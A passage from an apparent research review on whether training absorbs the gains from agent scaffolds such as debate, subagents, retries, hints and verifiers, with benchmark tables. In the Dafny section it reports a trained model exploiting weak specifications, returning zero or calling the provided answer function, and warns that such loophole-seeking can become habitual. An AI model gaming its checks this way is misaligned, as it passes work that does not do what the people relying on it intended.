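| Qwen3-8B | 88.2% | 88.5% | 89.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 69.1% | 70.0% | 73.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 41.9% | 51.8% | 53.4% |
| Llama3-8B | 75.3% | 76.4% | 77.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 51.1% | 75.3% | 73.8% |

The teacher and student were the same model only when Qwen3-8B learned from 8B debates. Its best gain in mathematics was 0.3 points, or about four problems out of 1,319, which could easily be chance, and its best gain on medical questions was under 0.2 points. Many of the other versions trained on these debates scored lower than the original model. Gemma-7B gained 24 points from the same Qwen debates, presumably because Qwen3-8B started out much better at mathematics than Gemma-7B.

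The Qwen3-8B result is weak evidence against the general claim that training can absorb the gains from debate, since the model already solved 88% of the problems and had little to gain. Its developers had probably also trained it to check and revise its own reasoning, which is much of what a debate between copies would add. Llama-8B had far more to gain from its own debates, partly because it often failed to finish an answer.

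A clearer test would compare two students of a 32B teacher, one trained on its debates and the other on solutions it wrote alone. Luo and colleagues don't report this comparison, but they did compare process-aware distillation with self-training, in which the student learns from its own attempts. Distillation gained 1.62 points on GSM8K and self-training gained 0.99, so the debates and the larger teacher together added only about 0.6 points over self-training.

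Raising the number of debating agents from five to 20 helped the larger student, Qwen3-8B, slightly, though by less with each increase. Qwen3-0.6B gained nothing beyond five agents and sometimes got worse, perhaps because it could not learn from such varied solutions. Luo and colleagues conclude that the size of the reward model matters more than the size of the student, but their comparison offers little support for this, since the smallest student averaged 42.63% on GSM8K with either a 0.6B or an 8B reward model.

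Training seemed to change how students wrote their solutions. Another model rated the students' checking of intermediate steps at 2.41 before training and 4.07 after process-aware distillation. The students absorbed the checking as written steps, but the extra checking did not always produce many more correct answers. Training on correct answers without any reasoning lowered Qwen3-8B's GSM8K score from 88.2% to 81.4%.

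Luo and colleagues also ran debates among five different models, which violates Li's third condition. Training on these debates added about half a point to Qwen3-1.7B and between 1.9 and 2.7 points to Gemma-7B. A single model can therefore learn something from a mixed team, but these experiments don't show that it learned more than it would have from the team's best member alone.

### Students that keep their tools

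AgentArk covers only reasoning. *Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) covers tool use, but it trained small models to use a scaffold instead of replacing it. The teacher, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, answered questions by repeatedly writing a thought and a piece of code, then reading the result. The code could do calculations or search a copy of Wikipedia. Students with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters learned from the teacher's successful transcripts and had the same tools during testing.

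Training covered the thoughts and the code but not the tools' output, so the students learned when to call a tool without learning to make up its result. This avoids the problem of a student writing "passed" without running a test.

The smallest model could hardly use the tools before training, averaging 1.8% across eight tests. After training, it averaged 19.2%. The 3-billion-parameter model rose from 21.2% to 33.6%, compared with 27.7% for a copy that had learned from the teacher's written reasoning and had no tools. But the copy without tools did better on one set of mathematics problems, scoring 61.8% against 54.0%.

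The teacher itself had dropped from 79.2% to 69.2% on those problems when it worked as an agent, apparently because it started calculating before thinking the problem through. Kang and colleagues had the teacher begin each transcript with the first step of an ordinary chain of thought. With this change, training brought the 7-billion-parameter student to 42.3% on average, above the teacher without tools (39.5%) but below the teacher with them (46.0%).

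Kang and colleagues say that their method does not directly improve a student's core reasoning. They got their best results by adding more scaffolding, which sampled eight candidate actions at each step, discarded code that failed and chose a result that several candidates produced.

### Where separate agents still help

In software engineering, whether subagents help can depend on how they are designed. *BOAD* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested a 36-billion-parameter model with and without subagents, which are agents that a main agent can call for part of a task. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs and other issues in public software projects, the model solved 49.8% as a single agent and 47.4% with subagents based on earlier hand-made designs. An automated search then tried out designs written by a Claude model and kept the most helpful ones. The best pair of subagents raised the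 score to 53.2%.

On a newer set of 300 issues, the single agent solved 12.3% and the team solved 20.0%. The researchers also used Claude to improve the single agent's prompt without adding subagents, which raised its score to 16.3%. Better instructions alone therefore achieved about half of the team's 7.7-point gain, and instructions should be the easiest part of a scaffold to train into a model. The remaining 3.7 points amount to only 11 issues, so the size of that difference is uncertain.

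Some of that remainder may come from shorter contexts. On the newer issues, the average length of the longest input in a run fell from 49,000 tokens to 36,700. The single agent often made long, unfocused edits, while the team tended to find the fault first and change less. But the main agent accepted its subagents' reports without checking them, so one wrong report could spoil the attempt. Teams of three to five subagents did worse than the pair.

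Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Use Subagents*, explain when shorter contexts should help. They treat each step of a task as a point and link two steps when the later one depends on the earlier one. A bridge is a link whose removal would split the task in two. For example, a comparison of two countries' economies may need only one figure from a long search through each country's statistics. Different agents can do the two searches and pass on just the figures.

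Splitting a task between agents saves more rereading as the task gets longer, because an agent rereads its earlier steps each time it acts. If every step has the same length, an agent working through 100 steps in one context rereads 0 + 1 + 2 + … + 99 = 4,950 steps. Two agents with 50 steps each reread 2 × 1,225 = 2,450, plus at most 50 for one result passed from the first agent to the second. Splitting the task therefore cuts the rereading roughly in half. Yuan and colleagues note that this calculation leaves out methods such as compressing the context, which could spare a single agent much of the same rereading.

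They compared a single agent with four kinds of team, each limited to four agents, on four benchmarks. All of them ran inside Codex, OpenAI's coding scaffold, so the comparison measures the effect of dividing the work, not the effect of scaffolding as a whole. Their own design, which creates a subagent only where it predicts a bridge, got the best results.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one agent | With subagents | GPT-5.6 Luna, one agent | With subagents |
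|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line tasks | 76.7 | 75.5 | 77.1 | 75.1 |
| Writing a whole code repository | 48.7 | 49.2 | 54.1 | 53.3 |
| Long research reports | 51.5 | 55.2 | 52.8 | 55.7 |
| Everyday office and personal tasks | 53.6 | 71.8 | 62.3 | 74.4 |

The other three teams did worse than a single agent on both kinds of programming task. Steps in programming tend to depend on many earlier ones, so a subagent with a fresh context may lack something it needs. Research and everyday tasks divide more easily. The everyday tasks averaged 2.8 bridges each, and DeepSeek's score peaked with a limit of four agents and fell to 64.0 with six. Letting subagents create further subagents also lowered the score.

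Training a single model is probably least likely to absorb these gains on long tasks that divide well. The gains depend on which text each call contains, and training does not shorten a model's input. Training could still reduce the gains if it taught the model to cope with long contexts. On everyday tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna scored higher than DeepSeek as a single agent and gained less from subagents (12 points versus 18), but two models are too few to show a trend.

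Working in parallel also saves time, and one model writing a single stream of text cannot match this by learning the other agents' skills.

### Training a model to direct copies of itself

Developers can also train a model to organise a team of agents, which moves the scaffold's decisions into the weights but keeps the separate model calls. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, did this with Kimi K2.5. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), the model learned to create up to 100 subagents and coordinate up to 1,500 steps. Training rewarded good results. It also gave extra rewards for working in parallel and finishing subtasks, but gradually phased these out. The subagents stayed fixed at first and later trained together with the main agent. Moonshot has not published the full algorithm, so others cannot easily reproduce the result.

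*From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) describes a similar system for online research that trains the main agent and its subagents together on complete runs. The system credits subagents according to how much their reports contributed. Extra subagents save time only if the main agent divides the work evenly, because it has to wait for the slowest one. If three subagents take 5, 5 and 40 steps, the whole group takes 40.

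Multi-agent systems can look better than a single model simply because they use more computation. In *s3*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by comparing a trained team with independent copies of a model that had trained alone. Both had the same number of practice runs and the same token limit per agent. The team had no leader or assigned roles, and its members could message each other at any time. During training, every member received the same reward if at least one of them solved the task, minus a small penalty for the tokens the team used.

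In one task, four copies of a 1.7-billion-parameter model searched a branching maze of 391 rooms for an exit. Each could write up to 8,192 tokens, usually too few for one copy to search the whole maze. The copies learned to claim different branches and report dead ends, which nearly halved repeated exploration compared with a team that could not communicate. Removing messages lowered the success rate by 19 percentage points.

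The advantage over independent copies was smaller. With four agents, it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With six, the team's success rate was about seven points higher. With still more agents, the independent copies also found the exit almost every time, so coordination mainly reduced the number of copies needed. The model had to start from demonstrations of good exploration, and without them the four-agent team had no significant advantage.

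In the other task, each agent had a private number, and one of them had to submit all the numbers in order. Li's conditions exclude this kind of private information, although the task would be trivial if one prompt contained every number. Four copies of a 0.6-billion-parameter model learned to succeed 93% of the time. When training rewarded each agent only for its own correct answer, they succeeded 13% of the time, because many learned to wait for the others' numbers without sending their own.

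With eight agents, the trained team still did far better than the alternatives, but every version struggled with 16. If each message gets through and is correctly recorded 95% of the time, an agent has an 86% chance (0.95³) of having all the numbers in a team of four, but a 46% chance (0.95¹⁵) in a team of 16. A larger team therefore needs more reliable communication from each member. Jha and colleagues trained each version only once, so another run might give somewhat different results.

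## Reinforcement learning with retries and hints that are later removed

Independent copies of a model can help without communicating, because only one has to succeed. When a program can check the answers, a very simple scaffold can sample many answers, check each one, and return one that passes. Reinforcement learning does the same sampling and checking during training, so it is a direct way to absorb this scaffold's gain.

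### Turning many attempts into one

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability *p* = 0.1 on each independent attempt. The chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right is pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, or about 81% for 16 attempts. A scaffold that makes 16 attempts and uses a perfect checker to select a correct answer therefore succeeds about 81% of the time, compared with 10% for the model alone (its pass@1). Training would absorb the whole gain if it raised pass@1 to 81%.

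In a common method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and a verifier gives each one a reward *r* of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then changes the probability of each attempt according to its advantage,

*A* = (*r* − *r̄*) / σ

where *r̄* is the group's average reward and σ is the standard deviation. If two of 16 attempts are right, *r̄* is 0.125 and σ is about 0.33. Each right answer then has an advantage of +2.6 and each wrong one −0.4, so training makes the two right answers much more likely and the other 14 slightly less likely. Over thousands of problems, the model learns to give straight away the kind of answer it used to find only after several tries. As in AlphaGo Zero's loop, the scaffold can then build on the improved model. At 81% per attempt, two attempts succeed 96% of the time.

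The method works only if the model succeeds occasionally. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that if every attempt in a group fails, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing about that problem from the rewards. If each attempt has a probability *p* of success, 81% of groups of 16 contain at least one success when *p* is 0.1, but only 1.6% do when *p* is 0.001.

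In practice, training absorbs only part of the gain. *SkillScaffold* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter model on τ²-Bench, where the model acts as a customer service agent. Before reinforcement learning, it completed 45.9% of tasks on a single attempt and 85.2% in at least one of eight attempts. Ordinary GRPO raised the single-attempt figure to 60.0%. Measured against a scaffold that makes eight attempts and always picks a successful one if there is one, the absorption share is (60.0 − 45.9) / (85.2 − 45.9), or 36%.

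The verifier also has to reward the intended behavior. In the MIT thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a model to write programs in Dafny, a language whose software can prove that a program meets a formal specification. The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581 out of 1. Tan read some of the programs and found that many exploited weak specifications. One task required only that the result not be negative, so the model wrote a program that returned zero. Another specification included a function that computed the answer, and the model's program called it. Both programs met their specifications, so Dafny was correct to accept them.

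Tan then used a language model to filter out tasks with poor specifications. In a new training run on the remaining tasks, the average reward reached only 0.247 and fell to 0.097 by the end. The cleaner rewards were harder to earn, so more groups presumably contained only failures.

A scaffold that returns any answer its verifier accepts can make the same mistakes, but training can make them habitual. The model learns to look for the loophole on its first attempt, and may keep doing so when its answers aren't checked.

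### Whether reinforcement learning extends what a model can solve

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training only makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, or also lets it solve new ones. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) began the dispute with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, which compared models before and after training on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts at each problem. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter model with 128 attempts solved about 9% more of the problems before training than after.

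For example, suppose a model solves problem A on 30% of attempts and problem B on 2%. Training raises A to 95% but lowers B to 0.1%. The average pass@1 rises from 16% to about 48%. But with 256 attempts, the original model almost always solves both problems, while the trained model solves B only 23% of the time, so its average pass@256 is about 61%.

Lucky guesses could also inflate a model's score over many attempts, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school mathematics problems. The original model had solved 25 of these problems, and for 24 of them at least one chain of thought was sound. They found that the original model already assigned reasonable probability to the trained model's solutions. They concluded that training had only changed how often the model used ways of reasoning it already had, whereas distillation from a stronger teacher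 could add new ones.

Some later results support this view. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program can check the answer, changed the probabilities of the model's outputs but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a test on 30 problems in which pass@1 rose by 2.1 points while pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. The fall in pass@64 is a difference of one problem, from 20 to 19, so the test is weak evidence, although the paper calls it "decisive".

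An objection to Yue and colleagues' method is that total scores can hide gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked the problems that a model had failed in all 256 attempts before training. The model began to solve some of them during training, but as training continued, it increasingly failed other problems that it used to solve. When training was restricted to problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the original model's level.

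However, a model can fail a problem 256 times and still be able to solve it. A model with a 1-in-1,000 probability of success per attempt fails all 256 attempts 77% of the time, and without any training it would solve the problem in a second batch of 256 attempts 23% of the time. Part of the apparent gain on such problems may therefore be due to chance, unless the comparison includes a second batch from the original model.

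*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests how making familiar steps more reliable could produce a new ability. The chance of finishing a long solution is roughly the product of the chances of getting each step right. If a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time, it succeeds about once in 27,000 attempts, and its chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) is under 1%. Practice on shorter problems might raise the success rate for each step to 90% without adding any new kind of step. The model would then solve the long problem on 12% of single attempts, and almost certainly at least once in 256.

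Cai and colleagues tried to extend the range of problems a model could solve. They sampled each problem up to 256 times to find those at the edge of the model's ability, and had a teacher write solutions to ten that it rarely solved and ten that it had just failed to solve. They trained the model on these solutions before ordinary reinforcement learning, and repeated the cycle three times. Across five models and three mathematics tests, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5. The new solutions came from a teacher, so this result fits Yue and colleagues' claim about distillation. But it also shows that a few examples can be enough to start reinforcement learning on problems where it would otherwise have nothing to reward.

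In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), researchers generated answers with the original model but substituted the trained model's top choice of token wherever the two models' top choices differed. These substitutions, at only about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the gain from training. A method that made the original model favour its likeliest answers did not consistently recover the gain on competition problems. So training does more than make those answers likelier, although it needs to change few token choices.

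Both effects seem real, and their balance depends on which problems the model trains on and for how long. Most of these experiments use fairly small models and short training runs, so they are weaker evidence about what the largest developers can achieve.

For a scaffold, losing rare solutions can matter as much as any gain. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) notes that repeated sampling helps most on problems that a model solves only occasionally, and that training can eliminate these successes. Its method tries to preserve them, and most of the method's advantage came from continuing to solve problems the original model could sometimes solve. Training that absorbs part of a search scaffold's gain can therefore leave the scaffold with less to add.

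### Hints that disappear during training

A hint can let a model solve a problem it would otherwise always fail. The model can then practise with the hint and, ideally, learn to solve the problem without it. In *PATS* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), the hints are short written rules, or "skills", such as cleaning an object before putting it away. A second model writes them by comparing successful and failed attempts. It adds rules while the success rate on a type of task is below 30%, revises them as the rate improves, and starts deleting them once it reaches 85%.

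Shi and colleagues tested this method on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. Before reinforcement learning, the model learned from demonstrations how to use such rules. The table includes a control model trained on the same demonstrations but given no hints during reinforcement learning.

| Success rate | 1.5B model, ALFWorld | 7B model, WebShop |
|---|---|---|
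| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 67.9% | 57.6% |
| Demonstrations, then training without hints | 73.6% | 73.7% |
| Demonstrations, then training with hints, tested without | 80.7% | 78.4% |
| The same model, tested with hints | 79.1% | 78.2% |

By the end of training, the hints no longer helped. The trained model outscored one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning by 12.8 points on ALFWorld and 20.8 on WebShop. Judging by the control, the hints contributed only 7.1 of those points on ALFWorld and 4.7 on WebShop, and the demonstrations contributed the rest.

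In a separate experiment with a fixed set of hints, Shi and colleagues measured absorption more directly. They calculated how much more probable the hints made 24 successful transcripts. After 50 training steps, this advantage had shrunk by 38.3%, which suggests that the model was learning to act as if it had the hints. But the transcripts came from only two game files, and 16 were from the same task. The 38.3% is also a change in the probability of certain text, not in how often the model succeeds.

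Success rates in that experiment show that training absorbed only part of the gain from hints. When tested without hints, the model trained with them completed 23.0% of tasks, and a control trained without them completed 17.7%. Restoring the hints raised the first model's success rate to 34.4%. Results varied by six to eight points between the five training runs of each kind, so the 5.3-point lead over the control could be chance, but the 11.4-point gain from restoring the hints is less likely to be.

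Hints that help most at first are not always the best for training. A ready-made library of 55 rules improved success early on, but a model that started with it ended at 70.2% on ALFWorld, compared with 80.7% for one that started with no rules. Training with GRPO works best on groups of attempts that include both successes and failures, so a hint that makes nearly every attempt succeed leaves few differences to learn from.

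Zhong and colleagues also use hints selectively. In *SkillScaffold*, the model first makes four attempts at a task without help, then writes four candidate skills based on them. The method scores each candidate by how much having it in the prompt would have raised the probability of the successful attempts and lowered that of the failed ones. It uses the best candidate only if its score is positive. The model then makes four more attempts, and all eight go into training. On ALFWorld tasks where the first four attempts had all failed, the success rate in the next four was 21.1 percentage points higher.

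For evidence of absorption, Zhong and colleagues selected training tasks on which skills had helped early on, and later tested the model on them without skills. Success rose by between 16.6 and 65.0 points on the four benchmarks. The comparison had no control model, and a model trained without skills would probably have improved on these tasks too. The overall test results give a rough idea of how much.

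| Benchmark | Later rise on selected tasks | Overall rise from ordinary training | Extra from the full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 19.7 | 20.4 | 8.6 |
| ALFWorld | 29.6 | 50.0 | 9.2 |
| ScienceWorld | 65.0 | 56.9 | 4.2 |
| τ²-Bench | 16.6 | 14.1 | 3.4 |

The first column comes from training tasks and the other two from test tasks, so they are not strictly comparable. Still, ordinary reinforcement learning produced similar or larger gains without any skills, so it could explain most of the apparent absorption. Choosing tasks the model had needed help with also tends to exaggerate later improvement, because some of its early failures were bad luck.

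A better estimate comes from a version of the method in which the model learned to write skills but never used them in its attempts. This version scored 90.3% on ALFWorld and 41.5% on WebShop, compared with 94.8% and 45.1% for the full method. Practising with the skills therefore added about four points on each benchmark.

### Deleting the scaffold from the transcripts

A developer can also remove hints from the training data. Liu, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *SkillCore*, began with 3.35 million transcripts of AI agents at work. In 3.2% of them, the agent successfully loaded a skill (here, a document of instructions for a kind of task such as debugging) and then continued working. The researchers deleted the request for the skill, the document and any mention of it from some of these transcripts, but kept the actions that followed. They then fine-tuned two models on the edited transcripts,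 so that the models would learn to act as the instructions advised without seeing them.

A control group of models was trained on the same transcripts with the scaffold text left in. The table shows how often each model requested a skill in a test where the instructions were unavailable, and how its work compared with the original model's on a five-point scale.

| Training | 8B: asked for a skill | 8B: change in score | 72B: asked for a skill | 72B: change in score |
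|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7% | – | 33.6% | – |
| Scaffold text kept | 44.5% | +0.42 | 59.5% | −0.37 |
| Scaffold text deleted | 2.6% | +1.23 | 0.9% | +0.45 |

Training on the full transcripts made the models more dependent on the scaffold, because the behaviour they copied included asking for a skill. Dou and colleagues had seen a similar problem when their model learned to call tools from an old scaffold. Both versions learned from the same work, so the difference between them must come from the deleted text.

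The scores are less certain than the counts of skill requests. Claude Opus 4.8 was the only judge, and it had also selected and edited the training transcripts, so it may have favoured work in the style it had chosen. Liu and colleagues trained each version only once. During the test, the models received recorded tool results instead of running their own commands, so the scores do not measure whether the work would have succeeded. Models that asked for a skill were also at a disadvantage, because the request used one of at most three turns. On SWE-bench Verified, deleting the scaffold text raised the larger model's score only from 43.4% to 44.8%.

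Deleting every request also taught the models not to ask for skills they did need. Some skills contain private information or instructions for a particular company's system, which a model cannot work out for itself. On tasks that needed such skills, the larger model's request rate fell from 65.4% to 7.0%. Adding one intact transcript for every four edited ones brought the rate back to 65.8%, but the model then asked for general skills about as often as it had before training.

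### One model as informed teacher and uninformed student

*PATS* and *SkillScaffold* rely mainly on rewards to help a model keep what it learns with hints once they are removed. A more direct method, also used by Zhao and colleagues, trains the model without the hint (the student) to imitate the same model with the hint (the teacher). *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) uses one set of weights for both, so the teacher changes along with the student instead of staying frozen. Only the teacher's prompt contains the "privileged information", which will be unavailable when the model is in use.

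In the main method, the teacher attempts a task with the hint. Training adjusts the shared weights to maximise

α × *J*_teacher + (1 − α) × *J*_student

where α, a number between 0 and 1, sets the balance. *J*_teacher is the teacher's average reward minus a penalty for behaving very differently from the student. *J*_student rises as the student becomes more likely to produce the teacher's successful attempts without the hint, with a similar penalty. The teacher therefore learns to use the hint in ways that the student can follow.

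The researchers also tested an on-policy version, in which the student makes the attempts. The student receives a reward for success and a penalty for each token to which the teacher, given the hint, would have assigned a low probability.

The hints came from successful runs by DeepSeek V3.1, a much larger model. Some listed DeepSeek's tool calls in full, some gave only the tool names, and others were summaries written by the model being trained. On a travel planning test, the best version of the main method raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 23.6% to 44.1%, compared with 27.5% for ordinary reinforcement learning. On a retail customer service test, the scores were 3.4% before training, 31.1% with the main method and 23.9% with ordinary reinforcement learning.

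Part of this advantage comes from a stronger model's help. A fairer comparison is with a model that was first trained on the same DeepSeek actions and then trained with reinforcement learning. It scored 31.3% on travel planning and 23.5% on customer service, so using the actions as hints worked better than copying them. Penaloza and colleagues report the best of several settings for each method, which probably inflates all of these scores somewhat.

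Transfer can fail if the hint changes the teacher's behaviour too much. For example, if a hint includes a customer's order number, the teacher can use it immediately, but the student has to look it up first. A student that imitates the teacher too closely may learn to guess the number. This may be why the on-policy version with the 8-billion-parameter model had its worst customer service result when the hints were full lists of tool calls, which contained the most information.

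Transfer can also fail because the teacher ignores the hint. When Penaloza and colleagues trained only the teacher and gave it just the names of the tools, its behaviour soon became almost identical to the student's, so the student had nothing extra to learn. In some of these cases the result was worse than ordinary reinforcement learning. Training teacher and student together was the most dependable option and the worst in only one of 16 settings.

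Commercial developers also use the technique. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), the company Cursor trained its coding model Composer 2.5 by adding a hint about the desired behaviour to the prompt and using the hinted model to teach the same model without the hint.

### Verifier feedback in training and during search

Tan's thesis includes one experiment that trains a model on a verifier's feedback and another that gives the feedback to a fixed model while it works. In the training experiment, a 30-billion-parameter model had up to four attempts at each Dafny task. After a failure, its next prompt contained the failed program and the verifier's error messages. Success on the first attempt earned a reward of 1, and each further attempt reduced the reward by a quarter, to 0.75, 0.56 and 0.42.

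On held-out tasks, success within four attempts rose from 5.4% before training to 31.1% at the end. The model had mostly learned to write better first attempts. In a log of 320 validation runs, 90 succeeded, 87 of them on the first attempt. The other three, 0.9% of all runs, succeeded after a failed attempt. After a failed attempt during training, the model often replaced its program with a nearly empty one instead of correcting it. The reward favoured early success, and successful repairs may have been too rare for the model to learn from them.

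Training with retries produced a model that gained little from retrying. This small gain does not show that the model had absorbed everything retries could offer, because it still failed more than two-thirds of the tasks. The error messages could have helped with many of those if the model had known how to use them.

The search experiment kept the model, GPT-5.3 Codex, unchanged and used Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The scaffold divided a theorem into smaller goals, tried to prove each one, returned Lean's error messages to the model, and combined the finished parts. Another component decided when to revise the approach. Of 26 tasks that the model had failed in a single attempt, the scaffold solved 18 (69.2%). With only a repair loop of up to five corrections, the same model solved 12 (46.2%). The full scaffold needed 3,231 model calls, about 20 times as many as the repair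 loop.

Feedback seems to have mattered more than dividing up the problem. An early version of the scaffold that split theorems but had no strong repair loop solved seven tasks. Adding one doubled this to 14 with only 18% more model calls. On 30 harder tasks from a cryptography library, however, the scaffold had solved two in an unfinished run, while the simple loop solved three.

The two experiments used different models, languages and tasks, so their scores do not show which approach is better. The approaches clearly differ in how they use computation. The first Dafny training run made about 200,000 verifier calls, but the resulting model can attempt any number of new tasks without further calls. The Lean scaffold made 2,938 verifier and tool calls on 26 tasks, and needs a similar number for each new set.

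Lean's error messages, like the failed test in the calendar example, follow from text that a model could have in its context, so training could in principle absorb much of what they provide. But running Lean also gives the user a guarantee that a proof is correct. Even if a model is right on 95% of its first attempts, the user still needs a verifier to find the 5% that are wrong.

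## Whether newer models gain less from scaffolds

If training absorbs the gains that scaffolds give, the choice of scaffold should matter less with each new generation of models. Outsiders can't see how a company trains its models, but they can run an old model and a new one in the same set of scaffolds and check whether the new model's scores vary less.

This spread measures absorption only indirectly. A direct measure would compare a model with and without a scaffold, but a model can hardly fix a bug in a large program unless some software fetches files and runs commands for it. Most comparisons are therefore between an elaborate scaffold and a simple one. If training absorbs the gains from scaffolds, the simple one should catch up.

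### Published scores across model generations

In June 2026 Guo and colleagues collected published scores for models in different scaffolds. The table shows the lowest and highest scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that a model completes by typing commands into a terminal. The SWE-bench rows leave out scores that companies reported for their own closed scaffolds.

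The last column adjusts for the ceiling at 100%, which leaves good models less room to differ. It gives the difference between the logits of the success rates, where the logit of a rate *p* is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). On this scale, a rise from 50% to 60% counts as 0.41, and a rise from 90% to 95% counts as 0.75 because it halves the number of failures.

| Benchmark and model | Lowest | Highest | Spread in points | Spread in logits |
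|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 38.8% | 15.6 | 0.74 |
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.6% | 53.6% | 20.0 | 0.83 |
| SWE-bench, Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 | 73.2% | 77.6% | 4.4 | 0.24 |
| Terminal-Bench, GPT-5 | 33.9% | 49.6% | 15.7 | 0.65 |
| Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.3-Codex | 64.7% | 78.4% | 13.7 | 0.68 |
| Terminal-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.0% | 76.4% | 18.4 | 0.85 |
| Terminal-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.4% | 80.2% | 20.8 | 1.02 |

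The SWE-bench rows seem to confirm the prediction. Moving from the worst scaffold to the best multiplied GPT-4o's odds of solving an issue by 2.1 but Opus's by only 1.3, so the ceiling on scores explains little of the decline in gains.

However, the Opus range mixes two models. The lowest score is from Opus 4, and the two higher scores (76.8% and 77.6%) are from Opus 4.5 and differ by only four issues. Opus 4 also scored 67.6% in another scaffold, so its own scores span 5.6 points.

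The range for Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a similar problem. Its lowest score dates from June 2024, and at least some of the other entries used an updated version of the model released four months later. Without that score, the range is 49.0% to 53.6%, or 0.18 logits, which is narrower than the range for Opus. The decline would then depend entirely on GPT-4o.

Ranges also tend to widen as people try more scaffolds, so comparing the same kinds of scaffold across models is safer. The next table compares mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of about 100 lines of code that leaves nearly every decision to the model, with the scaffold Anthropic used for its announcements.

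| Model on SWE-bench Verified | mini-SWE-agent | Anthropic's scaffold | Gap in points | Gap in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.7% | 10.9 | 0.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 72.7% | 7.8 | 0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% | 80.9% | 4.1 | 0.25 |

The simple scaffold does catch up in this comparison. It also gained on a fuller version of SWE-agent with editing tools, which led it by 10.4 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 7.5 with Sonnet 4 and 5.6 with Opus 4. Chance could easily move any one of these gaps by three points, but the gap narrows in both series.

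The result for Opus 4.5 depends on how much it reasoned. It scored 76.8% with extended thinking and 74.4% with a medium amount, and the lower score would make its gap 0.38 logits, slightly more than Sonnet 4's. Opus 4.5 may have been able to do without the elaborate scaffold only when it could write a long chain of thought. If so, training absorbed the scaffold's gains, but the model still needed to write out the steps.

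The type of scaffold that works best has changed too. GPT-4o did best in Agentless, which takes a model through fixed stages of finding the fault, repairing it and validating the repair. It did much worse in the original SWE-agent, where the model chooses each command itself. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an open-ended loop called OpenHands scored slightly higher than Agentless (53.0% against 50.8%). Apparently GPT-4o needed the scaffold to set the order of the steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet could often find a good order by itself.

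Terminal-Bench scores show no decline in the effect of scaffolds. The scaffold mattered about as much for GPT-5.3-Codex as for GPT-5, an earlier model from the same company. Guo and colleagues found 20 models with scores in at least three scaffolds, and the median spread in a model's scores across scaffolds was 13.6 points. The results are similar on WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, where GPT-4 scored from 20.2% to 33.0% depending on the scaffold, and the much newer Gemini 3 Pro scored from 51.2% to 71.6%.

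Extra computation may explain some of the differences in scores between scaffolds on Terminal-Bench. Claude Opus 4.6 did best in Meta-Harness, where it used a median of 755,000 input tokens per task, compared with 79,400 in Terminus 2, where it scored 62.9%. Meta-Harness also came from an automated search for better scaffolds, which may have tuned it more to this kind of test than to terminal work in general.

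Training may have absorbed more of the gains from scaffolds on SWE-bench because developers report SWE-bench scores with nearly every release, which gives them a strong reason to train for similar tasks. If so, a shrinking spread on SWE-bench would be weak evidence that the spread is also shrinking on tasks that developers train for less.

### Commercial scaffolds against simple ones

Claude Opus 4.6 had its lowest Terminal-Bench score in Claude Code, its own developer's scaffold, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had its lowest in Google's Gemini CLI. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous autonomous capabilities, had already examined whether such products beat simpler scaffolds. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

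In February 2026 METR compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with the same model in ReAct, a plain loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. It also compared GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5 in Triframe. In Triframe, one call to the model gives strategic advice before each action, several others propose actions, and others rate the proposals. Codex is a simple loop with a better file editor, and Claude Code is a loop that can start subagents. Both give the model much longer instructions than METR's scaffolds.

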